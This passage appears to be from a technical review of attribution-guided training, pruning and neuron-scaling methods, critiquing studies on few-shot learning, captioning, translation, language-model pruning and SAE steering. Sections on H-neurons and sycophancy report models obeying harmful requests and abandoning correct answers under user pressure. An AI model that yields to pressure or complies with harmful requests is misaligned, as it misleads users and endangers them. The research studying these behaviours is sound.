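Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The cross attention network showed the clearest gains with five examples per class, from 1.3 points on miniImagenet to 3.5 on birds. RelationNet gained much less, and lost 0.28 points on places with one example per class. Many of its differences are smaller than the paper's margins of error, which are about 0.3 to 0.5 points either way. Those margins account for variation between test tasks but not between training runs, so the true uncertainty is larger. The graph network improved on all five datasets with one example per class, from 0.1 points on plants to 1.8 on cars.

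These results are now mostly of historical interest. The image encoders had only ten or twelve layers, which was small even in 2020, and 44% accuracy on cars is much too low to be useful.

The researchers also looked for signs of their proposed mechanism, in which the method discourages reliance on a few specialized features. An ordinary classifier has a fixed set of classes, so it can discard information that doesn't help tell them apart. A classifier of cat breeds, for instance, doesn't need features of sofas or grass. In few-shot learning the classes change with every task, so discarded information may turn out to be crucial for a later task. If the mechanism is at work, activity should spread over more channels.

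To test this, they took a high value (the 95% quantile) of each channel's activations over the positions of an image, then measured how much these values varied between channels. The variation fell in all three models and on all four cross-domain datasets. Weaker activations alone don't explain the drop, since the average activation rose in the cross attention network. The result supports the claim that training with scaled features makes the network less dependent on a few channels. It doesn't establish that this reduced dependence caused the higher accuracy, and many forms of regularization (any technique that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely) could have a similar effect.

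### Fine-tuning captioning models

In *Explain and Improve*, Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to models that caption photographs. Such models sometimes mention objects that aren't there, often because the words for them are common in the training captions. For example, a model may write that a man is sitting on a chair because the training captions often describe men that way.

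These models generate captions one word at a time. At each step, the final layer receives the sum of two vectors: a context vector, which an attention mechanism draws mainly from the image, and a hidden state, which carries information about the words so far. LRP is applied only to this layer, which is linear, so the linear example applies almost directly. The method scores the entries of both vectors for the predicted word, normalizes the scores separately for each vector, and multiplies each entry by 1 + R, where R is its normalized score. It skips this step for words such as "a" and "the". If the model predicts "chair" where the human caption has a different word, the scaling raises the probability of "chair" and increases the loss.

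The researchers fine-tuned eight versions of the models on each of two datasets, Flickr30K and the larger COCO. The versions combined two attention mechanisms, two image encoders and two kinds of earlier training. For comparison, they gave each model the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, so extra training alone can't explain the differences. They then measured mean average precision on the 20 or 25 most frequent object words.

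All eight models improved on Flickr30K, by 0.5 to 4.3 points, with the largest gain from 60.70 to 65.01. On COCO, five models improved by up to 2 points and three got slightly worse. The three that got worse all used multi-head attention, which Sun and colleagues had found to be better at locating objects, so there may have been less to correct. They also note that COCO has more training data and a more balanced vocabulary.

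The captions did not improve overall. CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Most of the losses were small, but two COCO models lost about four points, one dropping from 107.4 to 103.0. The model with the largest gain in precision lost 1.1 points of CIDEr. Precision is also an incomplete measure, because a model can raise it by naming fewer objects. Sun and colleagues left out recall, the share of the objects present that a model mentions, because they reasoned that a caption need not list everything in the image.

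The method seems to help most with images whose human captions contain rare words. For each test image, Sun and colleagues counted how often the rarest word in its human captions had appeared in training. In most models, the images whose captions improved had rarer words than those whose captions got worse. But two Flickr30K models showed the opposite pattern, including the model with the largest gain in precision.

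Before fine-tuning, the researchers tested whether LRP could detect invented objects. They computed a heatmap over the pixels for each frequent object word in the Flickr30K test captions, which gave 1,027 correct words and 715 invented ones. The best single statistic was the 5% quantile of the pixel scores, which tends to be lower when much of the image counts against the word. Its AUC was 0.602, meaning that a randomly chosen correct word would score higher than a randomly chosen invented one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model's attention gate, which balances image against text, did about as well, with an AUC of 0.601, and needs no attribution method.

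The method for reducing invented objects depends little on this detection, which is too weak to be a good basis for it. Fine-tuning scores the inputs of the last layer rather than the pixels scored in the heatmaps, and it uses the human caption, not the attribution score, to identify wrong words.

### Relevance-guided translation

The method did not transfer well to translation. In *Relevance-guided Neural Machine Translation*, Tourni and Wijaya (2023) trained transformers to translate between English and French, Gujarati or Kazakh, and scaled each token's vector at every layer by that token's relevance.

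As they describe it, their version also multiplies each representation by R instead of 1 + R, so the representation of a token with a score of zero becomes zero instead of staying unchanged. The difference matters even more for negative scores. In the linear example, multiplying by R would change the three features to 2, −0.5 and 0.25, and their contributions to 4, 1 and 0.25. The second feature's contribution would change from negative to positive, so the feature would wrongly count as evidence for the class.

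They tried three balances of the two losses and compared them with ordinary training by BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. In 15 of the 16 French comparisons, which covered both directions and four amounts of data, none of the three balances beat ordinary training. Some scores were much lower. With five million sentence pairs, for example, one balance scored 30.71 from English to French, compared with 40.89 for the ordinary model.

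Results were mixed for languages with little data. From English to Gujarati, the best balance raised the score from 1.04 to 2.19, but from Gujarati to English the score fell from 2.65 to 0.73. All four scores are so low that the translations were useless. Results for Kazakh were more encouraging, with gains of up to 0.8 points, and the best model from Kazakh to English improved from 8.9 to 9.4. However, comparing the best of three balances with a single ordinary run favours the new method, so gains of half a point are weak evidence. Tourni and Wijaya call the improvement marginal and add that computing relevance made training much slower.

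### Learning to predict the attributions

The few-shot and captioning methods do not give the network attribution scores at test time. IMPACTX (Apicella et al.) trains a second branch to predict these scores from the image, so the classifier can also use them on new images.

First, an ordinary image classifier is trained to completion. For every training image, the researchers then compute a SHAP map, which divides the score of the correct class among the regions of the image according to how much each region adds on average when combined with others. A second network compresses the image into 512 numbers, from which a decoder must rebuild the SHAP map. A new final classifier receives these 512 numbers side by side with the features from the original network, which stays frozen. The loss is

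loss = classification loss + λ × squared error of the rebuilt map

Here the classifier receives the attributions as extra information alongside the existing hidden features and learns how to use it. The attributions don't scale any of those features.

IMPACTX raised accuracy in all nine of its tests, which combined three networks with three datasets of small images. MobileNet improved from 76.72% to 79.37% on CIFAR-100 and from 91.07% to 95.79% on STL-10. The gains were smaller where accuracy was already high. EfficientNet-B2, for example, went from 98.76% to 99.00% on STL-10. An Attention Branch Network also usually beat the plain classifier in these tests, but by less than IMPACTX did.

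It is unclear how much of this comes from the SHAP maps. The second branch copies most of the original network's architecture, so the combined model is nearly twice as large and has a second set of features that can learn the task. It was compared only with the original classifier. A fairer comparison would keep the branch but train it without maps by setting λ to zero, but the smallest λ in the search was 0.2. The maps also depend on the correct label. Even a poor explanation of the class "ship" could help if it differed systematically from the maps for other classes, because it would give the branch additional training in distinguishing the classes.

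### Putting the attributions into the loss

Other methods penalize wrong attributions in the loss instead of changing the features. In an early version, "right for the right reasons", a person marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and the loss penalizes the gradients there. Scaling by LRP scores doesn't require this outside knowledge, because the scores are computed from the network itself and training on the labels can correct them.

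*Privileged Attribution Constrained Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition* (Bonnard, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) applies such a loss to hidden layers, to make a network that recognizes emotions rely on the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. An existing program locates 68 landmarks on each training face, and the target is a blurred map of these points. The loss falls as the correlation between this map and the network's attribution map at a chosen layer rises. Attribution here is the activation times the absolute value of the gradient. The landmarks aren't needed at test time.

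The constraint improved accuracy only when it was loose. A plain VGG16 network reached 85.4% on RAF-DB, a set of face photographs. Forcing every channel to match the landmark map gave 85.3%, while constraining only the average map of half the channels gave 86.8%. The method worked best near the end of the network, where features are more abstract. On a larger network, it raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.5% on RAF-DB and from 62.1% to 65.8% on AffectNet, a bigger collection. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) applies the same idea to text, training a compact model so that its integrated gradients over words match importance scores from an outside source.

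Bonnard and colleagues also moved the landmarks at random by increasing distances. The network became less accurate as the landmarks moved farther, which suggests that their position matters. But even with the noisiest maps, it was more accurate than the plain network. The researchers point out that these maps still highlighted interesting parts of the face, so the test doesn't show how a map unrelated to the face would affect accuracy.

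### Would random scores work as well?

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found that the answer was yes for two other attribution losses, HINT and SCR. Both are used to train models that answer questions about images, and both push the model's gradients towards image regions that people consider relevant. The test set, VQA-CPv2, has different common answers from the training set, so a model that only guesses the usual answer does badly. The plain model scored 40.1%. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human information with its opposite, and then with random numbers.

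| Regions favoured by the loss | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant according to people | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in every pass over the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The choice of regions made no detectable difference. All the variants greatly reduced accuracy on the training data, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the losses worked by reducing the model's reliance on which answers were common. They tested this by replacing the attribution loss with a crude penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, including correct ones, towards zero. With the penalty applied to 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy. On a test set with the same common answers as the training set, where reducing this reliance is no advantage,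 HINT and SCR both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

The human information had some effect on the attributions. Models trained with it relied on relevant regions more often than the other variants did, but for only 20% to 30% of their correct answers. A loss can therefore move the attributions in the intended direction and raise accuracy without the change in attributions causing the gain in accuracy.

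*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such experiments understate what good grounding could do. In many training and test questions, the image features given to the model don't include the relevant object, so no loss could teach the model to use it. A common method that marks relevant objects by position selects 5.4 per question, while matching by meaning selects 2.6, so over half of the objects marked by position are irrelevant. This is a good reason to expect better results from cleaner data, but it doesn't support the original claim that HINT and SCR had succeeded by directing the models to the right regions.

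Random controls don't always give this result. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) do nearly the reverse of LRP scaling in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*. At each training step, they set the features with the highest gradients for the correct class to zero, so the network has to use the rest. In the linear example, this would remove the first feature and lower the logit from 3 to −1. A correct prediction then produces a large loss, whereas with LRP scaling it produces almost none.

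They tested this on pictures in four styles, training on three and testing on the fourth. The table gives the average accuracy of a ResNet18 over the four styles and five runs.

| Features set to zero in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.94% |
| Random | 81.22% |
| Highest activations | 82.91% |
| Highest gradients | 85.15% |

Removing features at random produces only about a quarter of the gain, so the choice of features matters. About half of the improvement came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 70.59% to 80.85%, while accuracy on photographs fell slightly. Huang and colleagues chose their settings by comparing accuracy on this same collection, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too high. But the lead over random removal is large, and the method also helped on other datasets, including ImageNet. *Excitation Dropout* (2018) uses a similar but softer rule, in which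 neurons that contribute more to the class are more likely to be switched off.

Oddly, amplifying the most important features and deleting them both help a network generalize. Both groups of researchers suggest that this is because the network learns to use a wider range of features. They may both be right, but disturbing the features in almost any way might bring part of the benefit.

A shuffled control, which computes the same factors but assigns them to the features at random, would settle this for LRP scaling. In the linear example, the new logit averages 3.75 over the six possible assignments of the factors 2, 0.5 and 1.25, compared with 8.25 when each feature gets its own factor. The features would be scaled just as much, but the scaling would no longer favour the predicted class, so if accuracy still improved, the attribution scores would not be the reason.

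None of the studies of LRP-weighted features described here, on few-shot learning, captioning or translation, reports such a test, and neither does IMPACTX. The closest is in *Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification*, which compares its method with one that adds random noise of a fixed kind to the features. This comparison used RelationNet in the 1-shot setting, with a different training arrangement from the one in the earlier table.

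| Training | Cars | Places | Birds | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.40% | 48.05% | 44.33% | 34.57% |
| With fixed noise | 30.09% | 48.12% | 44.87% | 35.53% |
| With LRP scaling | 30.00% | 48.74% | 45.64% | 36.04% |

On average, noise raised accuracy by 0.6 points and LRP scaling by 1.0. LRP scaling did better on three datasets, by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and noise did slightly better on cars. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.3 to 0.5 points, so this is modest evidence that the scores help more than noise does. The comparison is also imperfect, because the noise is added inside the image encoder while LRP scales the input of the final classifier, and the two are not matched in strength.

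## Removing and rescaling neurons in a trained network

A trained network can't adapt to having its neurons deleted or rescaled, so the results are easier to interpret than those of the training methods above. The conclusions we can draw about the scores depend on which neurons are changed and how.

Deleting low-scoring neurons to shrink a model tests only the bottom of the ranking. Suppose 10 of 100 neurons matter. If a ranking puts those 10 anywhere in the top half, we can delete the bottom half without hurting performance, even if the ranking places 40 useless neurons above them.

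One way to test whether a behaviour depends on high-scoring neurons is to delete them and see whether the behaviour stops. This test needs two controls. The first is to delete the same number of random neurons, which shows how much damage any deletion does. The second is to measure other behaviours, because if all of them depend on these neurons, deleting the neurons would stop the behaviour of interest along with the rest.

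Scaling neurons by several factors, rather than only removing them, shows how a behaviour changes with the strength of their activations. If the behaviour weakens steadily as the factor falls from 1 to 0, the neurons probably support it at their normal strength. A change at a factor of 3 is weaker evidence, because the neurons may never reach such activations by themselves, so they could affect the behaviour at that factor without normally doing so.

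### Pruning neurons with low scores

*Pruning by Explaining* (2019) introduced LRP as a criterion for pruning image networks. The procedure computes every unit's relevance on a set of images, deletes the least relevant units and repeats, with fine-tuning between rounds if necessary. The argument for this criterion was that a unit's relevance is its share of the output, but that is true only if the biases are also assigned a share.

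According to *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026), early studies found that removing a network's low-relevance parameters had limited effect on performance. Fine-tuning makes such results harder to interpret, because retraining can compensate for removing the wrong parameters.

*Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) avoids that problem by pruning without retraining. The method scores neurons on examples of one task, ranks them within each layer and deletes the same share of every layer. It beat the other pruning methods in most comparisons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues on using attribution-guided pruning to compress language models, discover circuits and correct particular behaviours.

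A pruning score also depends on the calibration set, the sample of inputs used to compute it. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested Wanda, a common method that scores each weight by its size times the strength of the activations it multiplies. The researchers pruned an OPT model of about 7 billion parameters and used it to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 77.42% with one calibration set, but with another it was 55.08%, little better than guessing. Wanda uses no gradients, but attribution scores also average over a sample of inputs, so they carry the same risk.

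### Deleting influential neurons to raise accuracy

Pruning normally keeps the neurons with the highest scores. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) deleted them instead in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*. They suspected that some influential neurons implement shortcuts, such as associating a keyword with an answer, that help on the training data but hurt performance elsewhere.

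Their score is a form of integrated gradients that scales a neuron's weight, rather than its input, from zero to its trained value. The target is the highest logit, so a neuron scores high if it contributes to the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They averaged the scores over ten examples of a task. They tried deleting the highest-scoring 5% to 40% of neurons, one layer at a time, and kept the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on a small sample. In Llama 3.1 8B, this is about 700 to 5,700 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer.

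The table gives accuracy before and after deletion on yes/no questions (BoolQ), exam questions (MMLU) and five-level sentiment ratings (SST-5).

| Model | BoolQ | MMLU | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.19% → 82.35% | 63.54% → 66.78% | 48.83% → 50.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.14% → 87.65% | 60.66% → 62.69% | 45.74% → 48.23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.04% → 84.43% | 70.17% → 74.59% | 42.53% → 52.85% |

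Deleting random neurons changed none of these figures by more than 0.03 points. Llama's gain on BoolQ was stable across five draws of the ten examples, with an average accuracy of 82.93% and a standard deviation of 0.65 points.

This is good evidence that high-scoring neurons influence the output far more than random ones. It is weaker evidence that the scores identify harmful neurons, because the search is what finds the harmful ones. It tries 256 combinations of Llama's 32 layers and eight percentages, and discards the layers whose top neurons are essential. A fair control would run the same search on random neurons, but Ali and colleagues don't describe one. The method also needs correct answers to choose a layer by accuracy, although computing the scores doesn't require them.

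The gain in accuracy is better supported than its explanation in terms of shortcuts. On BoolQ, deleting neurons found using examples that the model got wrong led to an accuracy of 79.81%, compared with 85.25% when using examples that it already got right. One would expect the opposite if these neurons caused errors. Ali and colleagues suggest that errors have many sources, whereas confident correct answers reveal the shortcuts more clearly. Alternatively, the deletion may merely correct a tendency to overuse one answer, such as "yes". Counting how often each answer appears before and after the deletion would test this.

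### Neurons for a language or a kind of reasoning

CRANE, the method of Le and Li, aims to find the neurons that a model needs for one language. For each neuron and language, it computes the kurtosis of the relevance scores across texts, which is high when most scores lie near the average and a few lie far from it. CRANE selects neurons with high kurtosis for one language and low kurtosis for the others, rather than simply those with the highest average relevance. It could therefore miss a neuron that contributed strongly and equally to every Vietnamese text, because that neuron would have low kurtosis.

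The full LLaMA2-7B results show how selective the sets are. Each column is a different test, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English set | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese set | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |

Deleting equal numbers of random neurons lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Deleting the English or Vietnamese set lowered it much more, but in all three languages, not only the set's own. The tests offer four answers per question, so guessing gives 25%. Deleting the English set removed about half of the model's lead over guessing in English, about 70% in Chinese and about 75% in Vietnamese.

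Le and Li also deleted the same neurons from the chat version of the model. Deleting the Vietnamese set now looked selective, lowering Vietnamese by 12.0 points, English by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2. But deleting the English set lowered Vietnamese by 7.0 points and English by only 3.1, and deleting the Chinese set lowered Vietnamese by 3.3 and Chinese by 0.3. Vietnamese fell most whichever set they deleted, so the model's Vietnamese may just be fragile. LRP seems to find neurons that matter to this model, but the language labels are unreliable.

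Han and colleagues provide a much stronger case for specialized neurons. They used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They then disabled the neurons for one task and measured accuracy on every other task. Disabling them lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

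| Domain of the disabled neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Neurons from other domains are a better control than random neurons because they rank equally high for their own domains. Differences in how fragile the tasks are can't explain the pattern, since each domain's tasks also suffered more from changes to that domain's neurons than from changes to other domains' neurons.

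In the main experiment, Han and colleagues replaced activations with those from a contrasting prompt. This alone tends to make the effect across domains small, because a neuron used in every task may have the same activation on both prompts, so replacing it changes nothing. However, they got similar results when they used averages or zeros instead. Some of the effect within domains must come from very similar tasks, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, so the 25.9% probably overstates how much dissimilar tasks share.

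### Scaling neurons linked to hallucination

Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means that they state falsehoods fluently and confidently. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict this. For each model, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that it answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time. At the tokens of the answer, they measured each MLP neuron's share of the block's output:

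share of neuron j = ‖vector added by neuron j‖ / ‖whole output of the MLP block‖

They then trained a linear classifier on these shares to tell wrong answers from right ones, with a penalty that drives most of the classifier's weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has only about 9 among its 458,752 neurons, and Mistral 7B has only about 160.

The share above does not account for anything after the MLP block. A classifier weight is not an attribution score, because the classifier selects neurons that help predict errors, whether or not they cause any. Both limitations make it especially important to intervene on the neurons directly.

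Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in six models. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when challenged, or obeyed a harmful request. These rates generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3 points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. But as amplification increased, Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, gave in to challenges more often at first and then less often.

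Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, of which hallucination is one result. They used a control with randomly chosen neurons when testing the classifier but not in the scaling experiment, so we can't tell whether tripling the activations of other equally active neurons would have the same effect. The selection of neurons also relied partly on interventions, since they set the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model answered trivia questions with the chosen neurons suppressed.

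Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, ran the experiment with a random control and measured wrong answers directly. They selected H-neurons separately for six subjects, including law, finance and computer code, and scaled them in three models by factors from 0 to 3. On the subject the neurons were selected for, setting them to zero raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant. Scaling random neurons had almost no effect.

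Vaddi and Vaddi interpret the neurons as markers of hallucination that don't control it. The classifier selected different neurons when they retrained it with different random seeds. On average, two of the resulting sets shared 47% of the neurons that appeared in either. The classifiers also transferred poorly to other subjects, with an average AUC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on others, where 0.5 is chance.

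The two studies measure different things. A model that misclassifies the sentiment of a financial headline is wrong, but it hasn't invented anything. The null result therefore undermines the idea that suppressing a few H-neurons can reduce errors, but it leaves open whether these neurons affect compliance, which Vaddi and Vaddi didn't test.

### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

A model that never gave in to users would also ignore their corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured yielding and updating separately. A model yields if it answers correctly but switches after the user suggests a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" It updates if it answers incorrectly but switches to the correct answer after receiving a note with relevant evidence. Averaged over four datasets, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 70.5% of the time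 and updated 60.7% of the time. Qwen3 8B yielded far less often (17.1%) but updated almost as often (53.7%).

For each behaviour, they scored neurons and attention heads by attribution patching, using the prompt without the follow-up message as the baseline. The target was log(probability of the correct answer / probability of the wrong answer). They then ranked the units by the absolute value of their scores.

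To check the rankings, they copied the activations of the top-ranked units from a run with a follow-up message into a run without one. Copying 5,000 units reproduced 63% to 85% of the message's effect on the target, while copying 5,000 random units reproduced almost none of it. For neurons, 5,000 is about 1% to 2% of the total, since the models have 229,376 to 458,752 MLP neurons.

Depending on the model and dataset, the lists for the two behaviours shared 38% to 90% of their top 50 neurons and 26% to 80% of their top 5,000. Random lists would share less than 0.03% of their top 50 and about 1% to 2% of their top 5,000. Ma and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that yielding and updating rely on shared mechanisms.

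Part of the overlap may come from how they built the rankings. Because pressure lowers the target and evidence raises it, a neuron that just helps write the chosen answer might score −2 under pressure and +2 with evidence. Ranking by absolute value would put it near the top of both lists. In three of the four models, the high-scoring neurons were most concentrated in the last layer, where one would expect such neurons. The random controls don't address this. A third ranking, for a neutral follow-up message, would show how much of the overlap comes from neurons that respond to any second message or take part in any answer.

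Training models to yield less to pressure often made them worse at updating on evidence. Ma and colleagues trained the models on pairs of replies in which the better reply kept a correct answer under pressure. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced yielding on a fact-checking dataset by 32.9 points, but it also reduced updating on evidence by 53.7 points. Across all models and datasets, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and in 9 of these updating got worse on at least one of two measures. But on questions about little-known people and places, the same Llama model yielded 41.9 points less and updated 9.6 points more. Training for both goals together still left a trade-off in 7 of 16 cases, though some of the declines counted were very small.

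None of this training deleted or scaled the shared neurons, so the overlap and the trade-off are separate findings. The overlap might explain the trade-off, but so might training data that teaches a model to repeat its first answer. One could disable the neurons found only in the yielding list, then the shared ones, and see whether updating gets worse only when the shared neurons are disabled.

Ma and colleagues tried steering whole layers and steering only the 50 top-scoring heads or neurons. When they removed the part that each behaviour's steering direction shared with the other's, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5. However, the test set had only about 120 questions, and many of the improvements amount to a single question.

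### Scoring models that reason step by step

Many current language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) asked whether importance scores still work for such models. The main experiments prune attention heads in four models that solve school mathematics problems. A head's importance is the increase in loss on chosen tokens when its average output replaces its actual output. The least important heads are pruned first.

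The tokens of the final answer are an obvious but poor target for scoring heads, because the chain of thought usually already contains the answer and the model only has to copy it. The loss on these tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, which corresponds to a probability above 99.6%. The target is saturated, like the capped neuron earlier, so removing most heads barely changes it and nearly all heads score close to zero. In the two models trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, a single head received 97% or more of the total importance. Pruning by these scores keeps that head and removes the others in almost arbitrary order.

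Mishra compared this with scoring the chain-of-thought tokens. From each model, Mishra removed the same number of heads that had cut its accuracy to about half when the better scores were used to choose them.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before pruning | Advantage of scoring reasoning tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 63.0% | 27.6 points | 18.8 to 37.3 |
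| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 74.0% | 32.2 points | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 118 of 784 | 71.2% | −1.1 points | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 118 of 784 | 91.2% | 20.5 points | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The choice of target made a large difference in the small models, where scoring the answer reduced accuracy to near chance. The results for the 7B models are too uncertain to tell whether the choice matters there too.

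Saturation doesn't fully explain the damage. As a control, Mishra scored the answer tokens with the chain of thought removed, which makes the answer hard to predict and the target unsaturated. Pruning by these scores was just as bad in the small models, 27.6 and 35.9 points worse than pruning by scores from the reasoning tokens. The benefit apparently comes from scoring the tokens in which the model reasons.

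Attribution worked well for choosing which heads to remove when it was computed for the right target. When Mishra instead removed the same number of heads by smallest weight, the accuracy of the 1.5B R1 model fell to 1.2%.

Researchers often judge pruned models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and equals e raised to the average loss per token. Mishra's detailed results are more mixed than the summary, which says that perplexity barely moves while accuracy collapses. In the 1.5B R1 model, pruning by the answer raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 3.18, which multiplies perplexity by about 24. Perplexity and accuracy did diverge in Qwen2.5 7B, where pruning by the answer gave a loss 0.35 lower than pruning by the reasoning but an accuracy 20.5 points lower, though that accuracy gap is uncertain. Measuring accuracy directly is sensible, but these data don't show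 that perplexity generally fails to reflect the damage.

### Single neurons, groups and general importance

Mishra then moved from heads to MLP neurons in the 1.5B R1 model. Removing one neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone could produce. Mishra computed the ranking on two separate halves of the data and correlated the results to see whether it was reproducible.

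| Neurons removed together | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

Rankings of single neurons were therefore noise, and only groups of about 100 gave consistent results.

The proposed reason is that the effects of single neurons cancel. Mishra took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of removing each whole group with the sum of the effects of removing its members one by one. Removing the group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the sum was negative in all 50. The group effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

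This shows that the measured effects can't simply be added up. Cancellation is a less convincing explanation, because the individual effects within a group summed to a negative number much larger in size than the group's own effect, rather than to nearly zero. Neurons might really interact in this way, but each measurement was below the level of rounding error, and a slight consistent error added up 100 times would look the same.

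Finally, Mishra tested whether some components matter specifically for reasoning. Mishra subtracted each component's importance on comparable non-reasoning text from its importance for reasoning, which should leave the part specific to reasoning. For attention heads, the resulting ranking differed from the ordinary one no more than two versions of it, each computed on half the data, differed from each other. For neurons, Mishra removed the top 1%, about 2,500 neurons, by each ranking. The loss on reasoning rose by 0.42 after removing the neurons ranked as specific to reasoning and by 0.70 after removing the generally important ones. Removing random groups of different sizes raised it by 0.007 to 0.085.

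This comparison is the right one for deciding which neurons to protect during pruning, and ranking by general importance does better. It isn't a good test of whether neurons specific to reasoning exist, because that ranking selects for damage to reasoning, and we should expect its top neurons to do the most damage. Testing for specificity would also require measuring the damage to other abilities and checking whether the "specific" neurons cause less of it.

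### Which earlier results are in doubt

The problem with the target mainly affects models that reason before answering. It doesn't affect the pruning of image networks, or experiments in which a language model answers directly, such as those of Ali and colleagues, though their method would need a new target before being applied to a reasoning model. Mishra also checked two recent methods for pruning reasoning models and found that neither scores the final answer after the model's own chain of thought, so the mistake is easy to make but may not be common.

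The finding about single neurons matters most for H-neurons. The set in Llama 3.1 8B has about nine members, far fewer than the 100 that Mishra needed for a reproducible effect, which is consistent with Vaddi and Vaddi's null result. Ali and colleagues deleted much larger sets. Han and colleagues' sets were also much larger, since 0.1% of the neurons in models of that size is several hundred or more.

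Earlier results on individual neurons, including the neuron for cold in Phi-1.5 and the 21 neurons that handle verb agreement, can also be correct. Those experiments measured the effect on the prediction of one particular word. Mishra averaged the loss over long chains of thought, which almost hides the effect of a neuron that matters for only a few words. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.05 on one token in a thousand, the average rises by 0.00005, which is smaller than rounding error. The effect of removing the median neuron is also a poor guide to the effect of removing the few at the top of a ranking.

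The finding about general importance is a more serious worry for the study of yielding and updating than unreliable rankings. The study's two rankings shared up to 90% of their top 50 neurons, whereas two noisy rankings would hardly overlap. But the shared neurons may be ones that the model needs for any answer. The same doubt applies to CRANE, whose English and Vietnamese sets damaged performance in all three languages.

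Han and colleagues found neurons that matter for one kind of reasoning and hardly at all for others, which seems to conflict with Mishra's results. But they compared prompts that differ in a single detail, which removes most of what the prompts have in common before scoring, while Mishra subtracted one noisy importance score from another. The models also differ greatly in size, with 1.5 billion parameters in Mishra's neuron experiments and at least 24 billion in those of Han and colleagues. Size or ability may matter, because Han and colleagues did not find separate neurons for the three kinds of reasoning in GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks.

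## Choosing which sparse autoencoder latents to steer

SAE latents give researchers far more units to choose from than neurons do. The SAE that Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use at OpenAI has 2 million latents for a single layer, over four times the number of MLP neurons in all of Llama 3.1 8B. The most direct way to find out what a latent does is to steer with it and grade the resulting text. At 100 completions per latent, testing all 2 million would take 200 million completions. Researchers therefore rank the latents by a score that takes little compute and steer only with those at the top, so they never test effective latents that score too low.

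### Four ways to make a shortlist

| Basis of the score | What it measures | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | How much more active the latent is on relevant text than on other text | One forward pass per text, for all latents together |
| Change between models | How much fine-tuning raised or lowered the latent's activation | One forward pass per text in each model |
| Output effect | How a strong push along the latent's direction changes the next-token probabilities | One forward pass per latent |
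| Attribution | How much the latent contributed to a given completion | One forward and one backward pass per completion, for all latents together |

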